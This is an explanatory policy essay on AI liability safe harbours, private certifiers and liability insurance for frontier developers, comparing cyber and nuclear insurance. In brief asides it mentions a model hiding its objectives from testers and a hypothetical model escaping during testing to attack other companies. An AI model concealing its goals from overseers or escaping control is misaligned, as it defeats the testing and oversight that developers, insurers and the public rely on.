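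Other proposals have required more than a developer's own paperwork for legal protection. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded developers from tort claims if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Connecticut passed a milder version in 2026, according to Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Its pilot programme allows up to five private certifiers, whose approval would help a company defend itself in court without making it immune.

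The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and must not have been reckless. The professional would remain responsible. This is more defensible than the Illinois shield, because a doctor can check a diagnosis and usually carries insurance, so the patient would still have someone to sue. But a doctor can't see a flaw that appears once in a million answers, and the developer would have less reason to look for it.

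Supporters of safe harbours argue first that developers need legal certainty. A developer that can't predict what a court will demand may waste money on precautions that look good in court but don't improve safety, or may withhold a useful product from hospitals. The suppliers that stopped selling materials for medical implants had the same worry. One of them, DuPont, won its lawsuits, but a rule that ended them early would have helped it more.

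Legal protection is also a much bigger reward than avoiding a fine. The hypothetical developer still causes $500 million of expected harm a year when it takes proper care. If strict liability would otherwise make it pay for that harm, protection is worth $500 million a year, more than 150 times the largest fine in Illinois. Protection with demanding conditions could even improve care at a company that couldn't pay for a disaster. If the conditions required $693 million of precautions, a developer with only about $37 billion to lose would meet them, just as it would under a negligence rule. The government would pay nothing, but victims would lose their compensation.

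Weil first objects that a shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow incentive to do whatever earns the shield. If a precaution costs $5 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm to strangers, but isn't on the certifier's list, a fully protected developer saves nothing by adopting it. Connecticut's approach handles this better, because if certification only halved the victims' chance of winning, the precaution would still save the developer $25 million in expected liability.

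Supporters can reply that a good certifier would soon add the precaution to its list. They see this as the main advantage of private certifiers, which are closer to the technology than officials and can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets" along these lines, in which governments set safety goals and license private regulators that compete to oversee developers.

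The weak point of most of these proposals is that the developer chooses and pays its own certifier. A certifier that demands a new $5 million precaution may lose the customer to one that doesn't. Weil compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the banks whose securities they rated.

Governments could revoke the licence of any certifier that was too lenient. Weil answers that officials would need expertise to recognise leniency, and that governments would be using certifiers because they lacked that expertise. This overstates the difficulty, since re-examining a few of a certifier's decisions takes far fewer experts than overseeing every developer. A bigger problem is that if the disasters a certifier is supposed to prevent are rare, a lenient one might look as good as a strict one for years.

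Supporters' favourite example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of electrical products. Weil points out that fire insurers backed it when it started in 1894 because they paid for fire damage. Manufacturers now pay for the tests of their own products, but people who buy a toaster want the mark to be reliable because they are usually the ones at risk if the toaster is unsafe. AI customers have much less reason to care whether a model's certifier protects strangers from cyberattacks.

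Changing how certifiers are chosen and paid could make their reports more reliable. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less. The gain might be smaller for AI, because it is easier to recheck a smoke measurement than an estimate of the chance that a model will cause a disaster. But stopping developers from choosing their own certifiers requires no technical breakthrough.

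Illinois has done part of this. It bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), though the developer still hires the auditor. Victims there at least keep their claims if an audit is lenient. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would similarly require the largest developers to hire licensed certifiers that report to federal officials. Weil would rather give the job to insurers, who lose their own money when they misjudge a risk.

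## How insurance weakens care, and how insurers can restore it

Liability makes a developer careful by making it pay for harm, but liability insurance removes that cost. The hypothetical developer that bore all $100 billion of possible harm spent $693 million a year on care. With full insurance at a fixed price, it would have no financial reason to spend any of that, because an accident would cost it nothing extra.

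Judges once took moral hazard so seriously that they doubted whether liability insurance was legal. *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* (Parsons, 2003) quotes an English court saying in 1814 that it would be illegal to insure against one's own wrongful acts, although shipowners in Durham were already insuring each other against collisions. The Soviet Union banned all liability insurance. Most governments came to accept it because victims need someone who can pay, and many now require drivers to have it.

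Insurance also never removes the whole cost of an accident. A 1994 British government report suggested that a firm paying £1 million a year to insure against injuries to its workers faced costs of £8 million to £36 million. Workplace accidents disrupt the firm's own business, but if a developer caused a $100 billion disaster that mostly hurt strangers, its uninsured costs would probably be a much smaller share of the total. Its care would then depend heavily on its insurer, and on how much of its conduct the insurer could see.

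### Leaving part of the loss with the company

Parra and Winter discuss two forms of partial cover: deductibles, and co-insurance, in which the policyholder pays a share of each loss. For either one, the insurer needs to observe only the size of the loss.

Deductibles work best for small, frequent accidents. If a coding agent causes several $500,000 losses a year, a $1 million deductible on each one leaves the developer paying for all of them. The same deductible would give the developer almost no reason to guard against the $100 billion disaster. On the invented care curve, a developer with a fixed premium would spend only $91 million on care even with a $30 billion deductible.

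A company without assets can't pay a deductible, so its victims may not be fully compensated. Parsons notes that British rules therefore forbid deductibles in compulsory employers' liability insurance, though an insurer may pay the injured worker in full and then reclaim part of the money from the employer.

Co-insurance can also make a company hesitate when it should act quickly. A policy memo, *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, suggests making AI developers pay perhaps 10% to 20% of costs above the deductible, but exempting them from paying this share for urgent work in the first 48 to 72 hours after they detect a problem. Without the exemption, a developer might try to save money by delaying the withdrawal of a dangerous model.

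### Charging less for more care

A risk-based premium rewards precautions before anything goes wrong, but the insurer has to observe the precautions or something closely tied to them. Suppose the hypothetical developer has enough revenue to pay a premium but no assets that a court could take. Left alone, it takes no care. The government now makes it buy liability insurance, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. If the insurer can see the developer's care, the developer minimises

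*x + p(x)L*,

where *L* is the policy limit, the most the insurer will pay. This is the formula for a company that could itself lose *L*. The figures below are invented.

| Policy limit | Care if the premium reflects it | Yearly premium | Care if the premium ignores it | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $693m | $500m | none | $2,000m |
| $50bn | $347m | $500m | none | $1,000m |
| $20bn | none | $400m | none | $400m |

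With a $100 billion coverage limit and an insurer that can fully observe its precautions, a company with no assets to lose takes as much care as one that could pay for the whole disaster. It spends $693 million on care, which lowers its premium by $1.5 billion. With a $20 billion limit, care costs more than it saves in premiums. If the premium doesn't depend on care, raising the limit makes the policy more expensive without making the company more careful.

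An insurer that can observe only some of the developer's care has an intermediate effect. If it can pass on only half of the savings from extra care, a $100 billion policy leads the developer to spend $347 million on care.

A premium that doesn't depend on the developer's care can still discourage activity. The developer must pay $2 billion a year for the largest policy, so it won't release a system worth $900 million to it. That is good for society, which would bear at least $1,193 million in costs if the system were released. But the developer also won't release a system worth $1.5 billion, which would have been worthwhile with proper care. Trout (2026) focuses on the benefit in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, arguing that premiums based only on a company's size, sector and scale of deployment would still make the industry pay more as its activity grew.

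Insurers often base premiums on past claims instead of observing care directly. A driver who has had three crashes pays more, whatever the cause. Parsons considers this the best way to control moral hazard where it works, but it fails when claims arrive many years after the carelessness. It also fails for rare disasters. A developer with a 2% yearly risk of disaster has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, while a developer with a 0.5% risk has a 95% chance. Ten years without a disaster would hardly help an insurer tell them apart.

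Better monitoring can make policyholders safer when insurers have plenty to observe. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were safer than average to begin with, and monitoring made them about 30% safer still. But a car produces useful data on every trip, while an AI developer may release only a few major models a year, which would give its insurer less to observe.

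### Inspecting, setting conditions and refusing to pay

Audits let insurers see precautions directly. In an article for the Cato Institute, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe pollution insurers that send engineers to landfills to check how the operators built them and dispose of waste. The insurer may know better than the operator which precautions work, because it has seen many other sites.

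An insurer of frontier developers would start without that advantage, since it would have only a handful of clients and no record of disasters. But Trout points out that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply to find its weaknesses, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor. Such tests are most useful for finding ordinary security flaws, and are less reassuring when a model can hide its objectives from testers.

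An insurer needs less information to set conditions of cover than to set prices. It could require a developer to test every release and be able to withdraw it within an hour. The insurer would have to check that the developer complied, but wouldn't have to calculate how far each precaution reduced the risk. However, the developer gains nothing by doing more than the policy requires. Private certification has the same drawback, but an insurer whose conditions are inadequate has to pay for the accidents that follow.

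The insurer can also refuse to cover a company. This would be its strongest power over a developer if the law required insurance to operate, but otherwise refusal would be little more than an inconvenience to the developer.

If an applicant lied about something important, the insurer can often cancel the policy and refuse the claim. Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that insurers can therefore accept most applications on trust and investigate only the clients who later file claims. With 200 clients and one claim a year, the insurer does one thorough investigation instead of 200.

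An insurer's threat to refuse payment is weak against a developer with no assets, because the victims lose their compensation and the developer loses nothing. A wealthy developer would fear a refusal much more, because it would have to pay the damages itself.

### Research that one company wouldn't pay for

An insurer needs to see what causes losses across many clients before it can know what research is worth funding. American car insurers jointly run an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. A few large insurers could agree to share the cost of this work far more easily than millions of drivers.

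The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical safety technique that none of five equal AI companies would develop alone. A single insurer covering all five would save $500 million in claims, so it would pay the $300 million for the research and give the technique to everyone. If each company had a different insurer, none of the insurers would fund the research alone, so they would have to work together.

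### Prevention or damage control?

Ben-Shahar and Logue made the best-known case for insurers as private regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argued that insurers are often better than governments at collecting information about risk and could create better incentives for safety. Once a client has paid its premium, the insurer saves money on every accident the client avoids. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require clients to take it, lower its prices and win customers.

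One example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. It discourages thieves from stealing cars in general, so some of the benefit goes to other owners. A single owner has no reason to pay for the benefit to others, but an insurer that covers many of the cars does. Insurers have often given discounts of 20% to owners who install one.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of what insurers do is limit the harm that insurance itself causes. If cover makes companies careless enough to cause 100 extra accidents, and inspections prevent 80 of them, the public is still worse off by 20 accidents. They also argue that a deductible shouldn't count as an insurer's safety tool, since it is just the part of the loss that isn't insured. Trout accepts some of this but answers that even a small deductible can change behaviour a lot. That is plausible where the first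 precautions are cheap, but wrong for the hypothetical developer.

The objection about competition is harder to answer. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million making a client safer and plans to recover the money over several years. A rival that spent nothing can then offer the client a lower premium. If the client leaves after a year, the first insurer can't recover the rest of its money, and the rival gets a safer client.

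Insurers also pay for liability rather than harm, so they can save money by preventing accidents or by making accidents harder to prove. Trout reports that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims have concentrated on teaching them to avoid lawsuits. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. As a result, the company learned less about preventing the next attack. An AI insurer could do similar damage by advising a developer to keep worrying test results out of its records.

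Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that each insurer gains in the short term when its own clients become safer, but insurers as a group would have nothing to sell if risk disappeared. Competition limits this problem because no insurer can keep a whole industry dangerous by itself, but a single insurer for all frontier developers might be able to. That insurer would profit most from research, but it would also have the most influence over the total level of risk. Compulsory cover would reduce the temptation to preserve risk, since clients would have to keep buying insurance as they became safer. A mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, would have even less reason to preserve it.

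### When other people change their behaviour

The debate so far has been about the policyholder. Parsons argues that liability insurance also changes how claimants, lawmakers and insurers' own staff behave.

Insurance attracts lawsuits because claimants prefer defendants who can pay. In the early 1980s, some American banks that had made bad loans fired the managers responsible and then sued them, to recover ordinary business losses from the managers' liability insurance. An AI developer and a friendly business customer might similarly describe a failed product as an accident so that insurance covers the loss. Criminals respond to insurance too. Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2020), in *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*, include kidnap insurance among the kinds of cover that can encourage outsiders to cause losses in order to extract money from the insured.

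Judges may find it easier to award damages when they know an insurer will pay. In 1994 a British judge awarded damages to a young man shot by an 82-year-old whose garden shed he had repeatedly broken into. Faced with public anger, the judge pointed out that the old man was insured. British courts are supposed to ignore insurance, but it is hard to know how often they fail to do so.

Such changes make claims less predictable for insurers and policies more expensive, but they aren't always bad for everyone else. American courts now leave victims to bear many of the financial losses from cyberattacks. If insurance made judges more willing to hold careless developers responsible for those losses, developers' liability would better match the harm they cause.

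Insurers' own staff can also take risks at other people's expense. Underwriters decide which policies to sell and at what price. When claims take years to arrive, an underwriter can sell cheap policies now and leave the losses to a successor. In 1999 the British company Independent Insurance reported claims equal to 61% of its employers' liability premiums, while five large competitors reported between 88% and 116%, so it looked like the best business in the market. It later collapsed, and its consultants couldn't estimate its losses on those policies. An AI insurer competing for new customers could make the same mistake for years before a disaster exposed it.

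### When insurance does more good than harm

Trout frames this dispute as a comparison with what companies would have done without insurance. The net regulatory effect is the harm prevented by insurers' safety efforts minus the harm added by the moral hazard their cover creates. It can be positive only if companies would take too little care without insurance.

In another invented example, the developer has $50 billion to lose, so it spends $347 million on care without insurance. It then buys $100 billion of cover with no deductible. Its spending on care now depends on how much of the savings from extra care the insurer passes on through the premium.

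| Arrangement | Care per year | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $347m | 1% |
| Insurer passes on 40% of the savings | $235m | 1.25% |
| Insurer passes on 75% | $549m | 0.67% |
| Insurer passes on everything | $693m | 0.5% |

Insurance improves safety here only if the insurer passes on more than half of the savings. The threshold is 25% for a developer with no assets, because it would have taken no care without insurance. If a developer could already pay the full $100 billion, a risk-based premium can at best restore the care it would have taken without insurance.

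The first part of the framework is therefore to look for reasons why care is already too low. These include limited assets, safety research that competitors can copy, and the expectation of a government rescue. Trout adds that people often treat a very small chance as no chance, that founders of start-ups tend to be overconfident, and that managers who expect to change jobs in a few years have little reason to worry about an accident that may come later. With a premium, the company pays this year for the risk of a later accident.

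Insurers have to think about rare losses more systematically than most managers do, and take a much longer view. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, so an insurer should fail about once in 200 years. The rules put less pressure on insurers to plan for anything rarer.

Premiums alone wouldn't correct the race between developers. Even with accurately priced premiums, the two developers in the earlier example would face the same choice, so each would still spend only $144 million on care. An insurer that covered both would have no stake in which one won, and it could make full care a condition of cover for both. Neither would lose its place in the race, and each would be $451 million a year better off. However, if the developers could choose between insurers, one could move to an insurer without this condition.

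The second part of Trout's framework covers whether insurers are likely to work at reducing their clients' risks. They make more effort for a few large clients than for thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more attention. Specialised insurers and mutuals have better records than general insurers. Stable law also helps, because an insurer can't price claims or plan research if courts keep changing the rules.

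Based on these two tests, Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic non-product accidents, such as a model that escapes during testing and attacks other companies. The victims aren't customers and can't punish the developer by buying elsewhere, so an insurer has more carelessness to correct. Overconfidence also does the most damage when disasters are too rare for anyone to learn from them. And an insurer that could lose billions on one policy can't afford to underprice it and adjust the price after claims come in.

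Research on pollution insurance offers some support. According to Trout, cover for large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have increased it and at best reduced it slightly. But engineers understand how storage tanks leak, whereas the evidence about which precautions work is weakest for frontier AI, even though the reasons for wanting an insurer's help are strongest there. If insurers couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones, the last two columns of the first table would be a better guide than the pollution research. Insurers also prefer by default to exclude large disasters, so any reduction in harm would probably depend on compulsory cover.

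Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and could gain from more demand for cover. Trout says the research was finished before the job began, and that the company didn't fund it and may not share its conclusions. The conflict of interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, especially its choice of examples, though the paper also discusses many cases where insurance made safety worse.

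### Harm that insurance can't reach

Insurance adds nothing if the developer would never have had to pay. Suppose that, in the earlier example of an attack on payment systems, courts recognise only $20 billion of the $100 billion of harm. A $100 billion policy would then cost at most $400 million a year, because the insurer would never expect to pay more than $20 billion. The hypothetical developer would take no care, just as it does with a $20 billion limit. Trout agrees that insurance can regulate only the harms that liability covers, and argues that evidence that insurers prevent a particular harm would be a reason to make developers liable for it.

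Insurers' incentives also depend on the type of liability. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does. An insurer therefore has good reason to bring its worst clients up to the usual standard, but may have little reason to pay for a discovery that raises the standard for all of them. Strict liability gives both insurers and developers a reason to pay for such discoveries, and it reduces the benefit of hiding evidence of carelessness.

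A company also can't insure itself against harm it causes on purpose. The criminal who used a model to attack a clinic couldn't buy cover for the attack, so no insurer could influence the criminal's behaviour. "Insurers will never replace the police," Trout writes. But if the developer carelessly failed to block the criminal, that mistake was an accident, so an insurer could cover it and insist on better safeguards. The mistake would still be harder to insure than an ordinary fault, because criminals look for ways around the safeguards an insurer requires.

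The difficult cases involve a developer that didn't want the harm but knew it was likely. Parsons explains that insurers find it hard to write policies that exclude recklessness. They can examine what a company did just before an explosion, but when harm built up gradually, they have to work out what the company knew over several years. A developer's internal tests might show what it knew. If the tests predicted the harm and the company released the model anyway, refusing to pay would keep the insurer from funding recklessness but could leave the victims with nothing.

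## What cyber and nuclear insurance did for safety

Insurers have covered companies against hacking for more than 20 years and nuclear power plants against accidents for almost 70. Cyber insurers don't seem to have made their clients noticeably safer. Nuclear insurers became part of a system of inspections, and people who have studied that system rate it highly.

### What cyber insurers couldn't learn

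Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of those people sued. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 survey in which companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs after a breach, slightly more than they spent on finding and investigating it. Insurers began to cover those legal costs, and later extended coverage to ransomware and other attacks.

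In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to make the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would use their claims records to find out which defences worked, then charge less to companies that adopted them. Policies come up for renewal every year, so insurers could also adapt much faster than regulators.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers never got the information this plan required. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, which they usually kept quiet about. Insurers' own records went out of date because attackers, unlike fires, change their methods when defences improve.

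Insurers also relied on long questionnaires to judge a client's security. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have a few old accounts without it. A technical inspection might find those accounts, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep their checks light. An insurer that insisted on stricter checks could lose the client to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before.

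Even a discount may be too small to persuade a company to invest in security. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, gives the example of a company that would have to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit.

Investigations after a breach should have shown insurers which defences had failed, but often didn't. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 investigators, lawyers, insurers and others to find out why. A client that discovers an attack calls its insurer's hotline, where a law firm usually answers and recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. The lawyer often hires the investigators, because American courts may then keep the findings confidential.

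Most of the people interviewed for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) said that after a breach, lawyers discouraged formal reports or written advice on how to fix the problem. Some lawyers edited reports to obscure the cause. The paper also found that lawyers routinely refused to give insurers anything in writing, for fear of losing legal privilege. An insurer could therefore pay for an investigation and never find out which precaution would have prevented the attack.

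This secrecy prevents insurers from comparing precautions across thousands of claims. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest keeping investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, but requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence about each attack. The interviews explain well why insurers learned so little, but they can't show how many breaches better records would have prevented.

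### After the ransomware losses

In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge in claims for ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. They doubled or tripled many clients' premiums and became stricter about whom they covered. Allianz turned down an airport whose weaknesses included remote access without multi-factor authentication, according to the Geneva Association. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

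In a 2024 survey by Sophos, which sells security products, 76% of companies said they had spent more on security to apply for insurance. That is some evidence that insurers' conditions for cover can improve security even when their prices don't. But a wave of ransomware gave companies other reasons to improve their defences, and a survey can't show what they would have done without insurance.

Cyber insurers' finances recovered after 2021, but that is weak evidence that their clients became safer. Trout reports that in 2017 insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost them about $3 billion. The share rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then fell back. If an insurer doubles its premiums and claims stay the same, the share halves even though no attacks were prevented. Insurers also limited their losses by excluding some state-sponsored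 attacks and selling less cover to each client.

Trout attributes the surge mostly to the pandemic, when companies sent their staff home faster than they could secure their networks. That probably made the surge worse, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it had already begun in 2019.

### Do insured companies suffer fewer breaches?

*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) found that large and medium-sized publicly traded American companies with cyber insurance were more exposed to attack, and suffered more attacks, than those without it. Oyima-Antseleve concluded that companies were buying insurance instead of better defences. But companies that know they are in danger also have more reason to buy insurance, which could also explain the result.

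Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen found evidence of adverse selection in the records of a large American broker. According to the Geneva Association's summary, companies were more likely to apply for cover after an attack or after their security score got worse. Ning found no sign of moral hazard, because companies that bought insurance didn't go on to have worse scores or more incidents.

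*MythBusters* (2026), a study by the broker Marsh and the same university, reached a similar result for ransomware. It used more than ten years of records on companies with revenue below $1 billion. The researchers grouped companies whose risk had followed similar trends, then compared those that bought insurance with those that didn't. Buyers had no significant increase in attacks afterwards.

This design is much better than a simple comparison, but Marsh earns money from selling insurance. The two studies also share a university and may share some data, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be. A study can also miss an effect because the effect is small or the data are noisy.

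The 2012 plan aimed to make companies safer through insurance, but neither study reported that effect. Ning also found that security scores had no meaningful effect on premiums, as Schwarcz and Wolff would expect. The net effect of cyber insurance on companies' safety may therefore be close to zero, either because insurance changed little or because insurers' conditions roughly offset any carelessness it encouraged.

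There is less evidence on whether insurance makes attacks less costly. Insurers give clients quick access to specialists, which probably helps small companies that have none. But a policy can also change how much a criminal demands. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, models this as a bargain. A company will pay a ransom of up to

*b + M<sub>r</sub> − M<sub>b</sub>*,

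where *b* is its loss if it refuses, *M<sub>r</sub>* is what the insurer contributes if it pays, and *M<sub>b</sub>* is what the insurer contributes if it refuses.

Suppose refusing to pay a ransom would cost a company $5 million. Without insurance, the most it would pay is $5 million. A policy that covers $4 million of the losses from refusing lowers that maximum to $1 million, while one that instead contributes $3 million to the ransom raises it to $8 million. A criminal who can read the policy will adjust the demand, and some ransomware groups search their victims' files for one. If criminals can't see policies and uninsured companies couldn't raise much cash, insurance can increase what criminals earn. Perdikakis finds that limiting coverage for ransoms can prevent this. The model assumes that insurance doesn't affect precautions, so it applies only to what happens after a break-in.

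### How the Price–Anderson Act works

In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act, which requires operators to carry insurance and limits their liability to the public after an accident. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, so that no single company would bear a whole loss.

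The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service (2025).

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | The insurers' pool | $500m |
| Retrospective payments | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, $158m per reactor | $15.0bn |
| Possible 5% surcharge | The same owners | $0.75bn |
| Total | | $16.3bn |

A retrospective payment is an insurance premium that reactor owners pay only after an accident at any reactor, theirs or another owner's, has used up the first $500 million of insurance coverage. They can spread the payment over several years, at about $25 million per reactor a year.

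The total is also the limit on liability. If the damage were greater, Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should pay more. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima disaster would cost about ¥13.5 trillion (roughly $120 billion), about seven times the American limit.

A company with one reactor would owe the same $158 million retrospective payment whether the accident happened at its own plant or at somebody else's. This gives it a reason to worry about every other plant, but no extra reason to look after its own.

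Nuclear operators have a reason to prevent accidents apart from liability, because a serious accident would almost certainly wreck their own very expensive plant. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million for the public's claims and the legal costs, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion.

The payments can still justify spending on other companies' safety. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of an accident large enough to use up the fund. With 95 reactors, the chance of at least one such accident is about 0.95% a year, so the expected annual payment is $1.5 million per reactor, or about $140 million for the industry. If shared inspections halved the risk, owners would save about $70 million a year in expected payments alone.

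### Inspections by insurers and by other operators

The insurers' pool sends engineers to inspect each plant and make recommendations to the operator. It also uses the results to rate the plant, and the rating can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout cites research showing that the ratings match government safety reports and a normally secret safety index from the industry's own inspectors. The pool therefore seems to price real differences in safety, which most cyber insurers couldn't do. But the match doesn't show that the surcharges made operators more careful.

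Nuclear insurers may also have judged the overall danger better than the government did. According to a 1981 study, their premiums implied that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once every 400 years of operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

This is encouraging evidence about a rare risk, but the comparison makes the insurers look better than it should. The 1981 study came after Three Mile Island, while the government report came before it. Insurers also charge extra when they are uncertain, so their premiums overstate the risk they expect. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident, compared with the roughly ten implied by the insurers' figure. Either plants became much safer or the insurers had been too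 pessimistic.

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose staff inspect plants and spread methods that work well. Insurance helps keep operators in INPO, according to Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to INPO.

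INPO has occasionally used its influence forcefully. In the late 1980s it helped remove the two top executives of the utility that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The utility had ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO shared them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission had already shut down the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The plant was therefore losing money every day, and the commission could keep it closed.

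The evidence that INPO made plants safer comes mainly from detailed histories and interviews. The effect is hard to measure because every American operator joined and the government tightened its own rules over the same period. Trout attributes the success of self-regulation partly to peer pressure, the constant threat of regulation and operators' fear that another accident could end the industry, so insurance can account for only part of that success.

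### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay to insure the damage above it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges in its fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance* that the cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. Estimates of the cap's value vary greatly.

| Estimate | Value per reactor each year | For 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
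| Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell, 1990 | $22m | $2.1bn |
| Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes, 1998 | $2.3m | $220m |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | $0.6m | $57m |

The 1998 estimate corrected an error in the 1990 one. These figures are not adjusted for later inflation, but inflation affects them much less than the assumed chance of a disaster does. If an accident would cost $100 billion more than the cap, the cap is worth $10 million a year to the operator of a reactor with a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk, but only $100,000 a year if the risk is 1 in a million.

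Trout defends a cap on the grounds that bankruptcy would limit what a company pays anyway. If a plant's owner has $5 billion, victims can collect at most $5 billion without the scheme and more than three times as much with it. Under the scheme, they also don't have to prove that the operator was careless after a major accident. The argument works for small owners, but an owner with $60 billion could have paid far more than the scheme requires, so the cap moves part of the loss to victims or taxpayers.

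Such a low cap would be dangerous if liability were the main thing keeping plants safe. The hypothetical AI developer spent nothing on care when it had less than $25 billion at stake. Nuclear operators spend a great deal on it because they could lose their plants and because government inspectors require it.

### Which case does frontier AI resemble?

*Catastrophic Liability* treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI because both could cause more harm than ordinary compensation can cover. Critics object that nuclear weapons have physical limits and central control that AI lacks. The paper answers that it compares AI to power plants, not weapons, but power plants have physical limits too. How well the parallel works depends on what insurers would have to do.

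| | Cyber insurance | Nuclear insurance | Insurance for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholders | Millions | Owners of 95 reactors | A handful |
| Can insurers see precautions? | Only partly | Mostly | Partly, with full access |
| How fast does the risk change? | Constantly | Slowly | Every few months |
| Do policyholders pay for each other's accidents? | No | Yes | No |
| Government inspection | Little | Constant | Very little |

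The strongest reason to expect better results than in cyber insurance is that insurers of frontier AI would have few policyholders to inspect. Woods and colleagues note that at least four million American firms had cyber cover in 2020. Inspecting each of them for $20,000 would have cost $80 billion, while the whole market collected $6.5 billion in premiums in 2021. Inspecting ten frontier developers for $2 million each would cost $20 million.

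This advantage disappears when insurers cover the businesses that use AI. An insurer covering thousands of retailers and law firms would probably have to rely on questionnaires, and one faulty model could lead many of them to file claims at once, just as a flaw in Windows could for a cyber insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff's warnings apply well to this market, while Trout's optimism is about covering a few developers for catastrophes.

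A developer's precautions fall somewhere between the nuclear and cyber cases. Inspectors could check who has access to model weights or whether engineers can shut a system down quickly, much as they would check a nuclear plant's pumps and procedures. But nuclear insurers had few accidents to study and could still trace how one failure would lead to the next, because engineers understand how reactors overheat. Nobody yet understands frontier models well enough to do this reliably. Lawyers could also hide a developer's test results from its insurer, as they hid breach reports from cyber insurers, unless the policy or the law required the developer to share them.

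AI risks change at a speed much closer to that of cyber risks than nuclear ones. A nuclear insurer can inspect the same reactor every year for 40 years, while an AI developer might replace a model before the insurer's second visit. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidental AI failures should in theory be easier to predict than deliberate attacks, but they expect most of the data to go out of date too quickly to help. Insurers might do better to rate how a developer tests, secures and withdraws its models, because those practices last longer than any one model.

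AI developers, like nuclear operators, suffer when a competitor's accident damages the industry's reputation. Unlike nuclear operators, they don't have to help pay the competitor's victims, and they compete much harder than the regulated utilities that founded INPO. A utility in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Georgia run its reactor safely, but a developer that shared its best safety methods might help a rival release a better model first. An AI accident can also harm outsiders without destroying anything the developer owns, so developers lack the reactor owner's strongest private reason to be careful.

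The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI in this comparison is government inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown, whereas the state laws on frontier AI mostly require reports. Trout suggests that insurers might regulate catastrophic AI risks more effectively than public institutions currently can, but the nuclear record can't confirm this because nuclear insurers have always worked alongside a powerful regulator.

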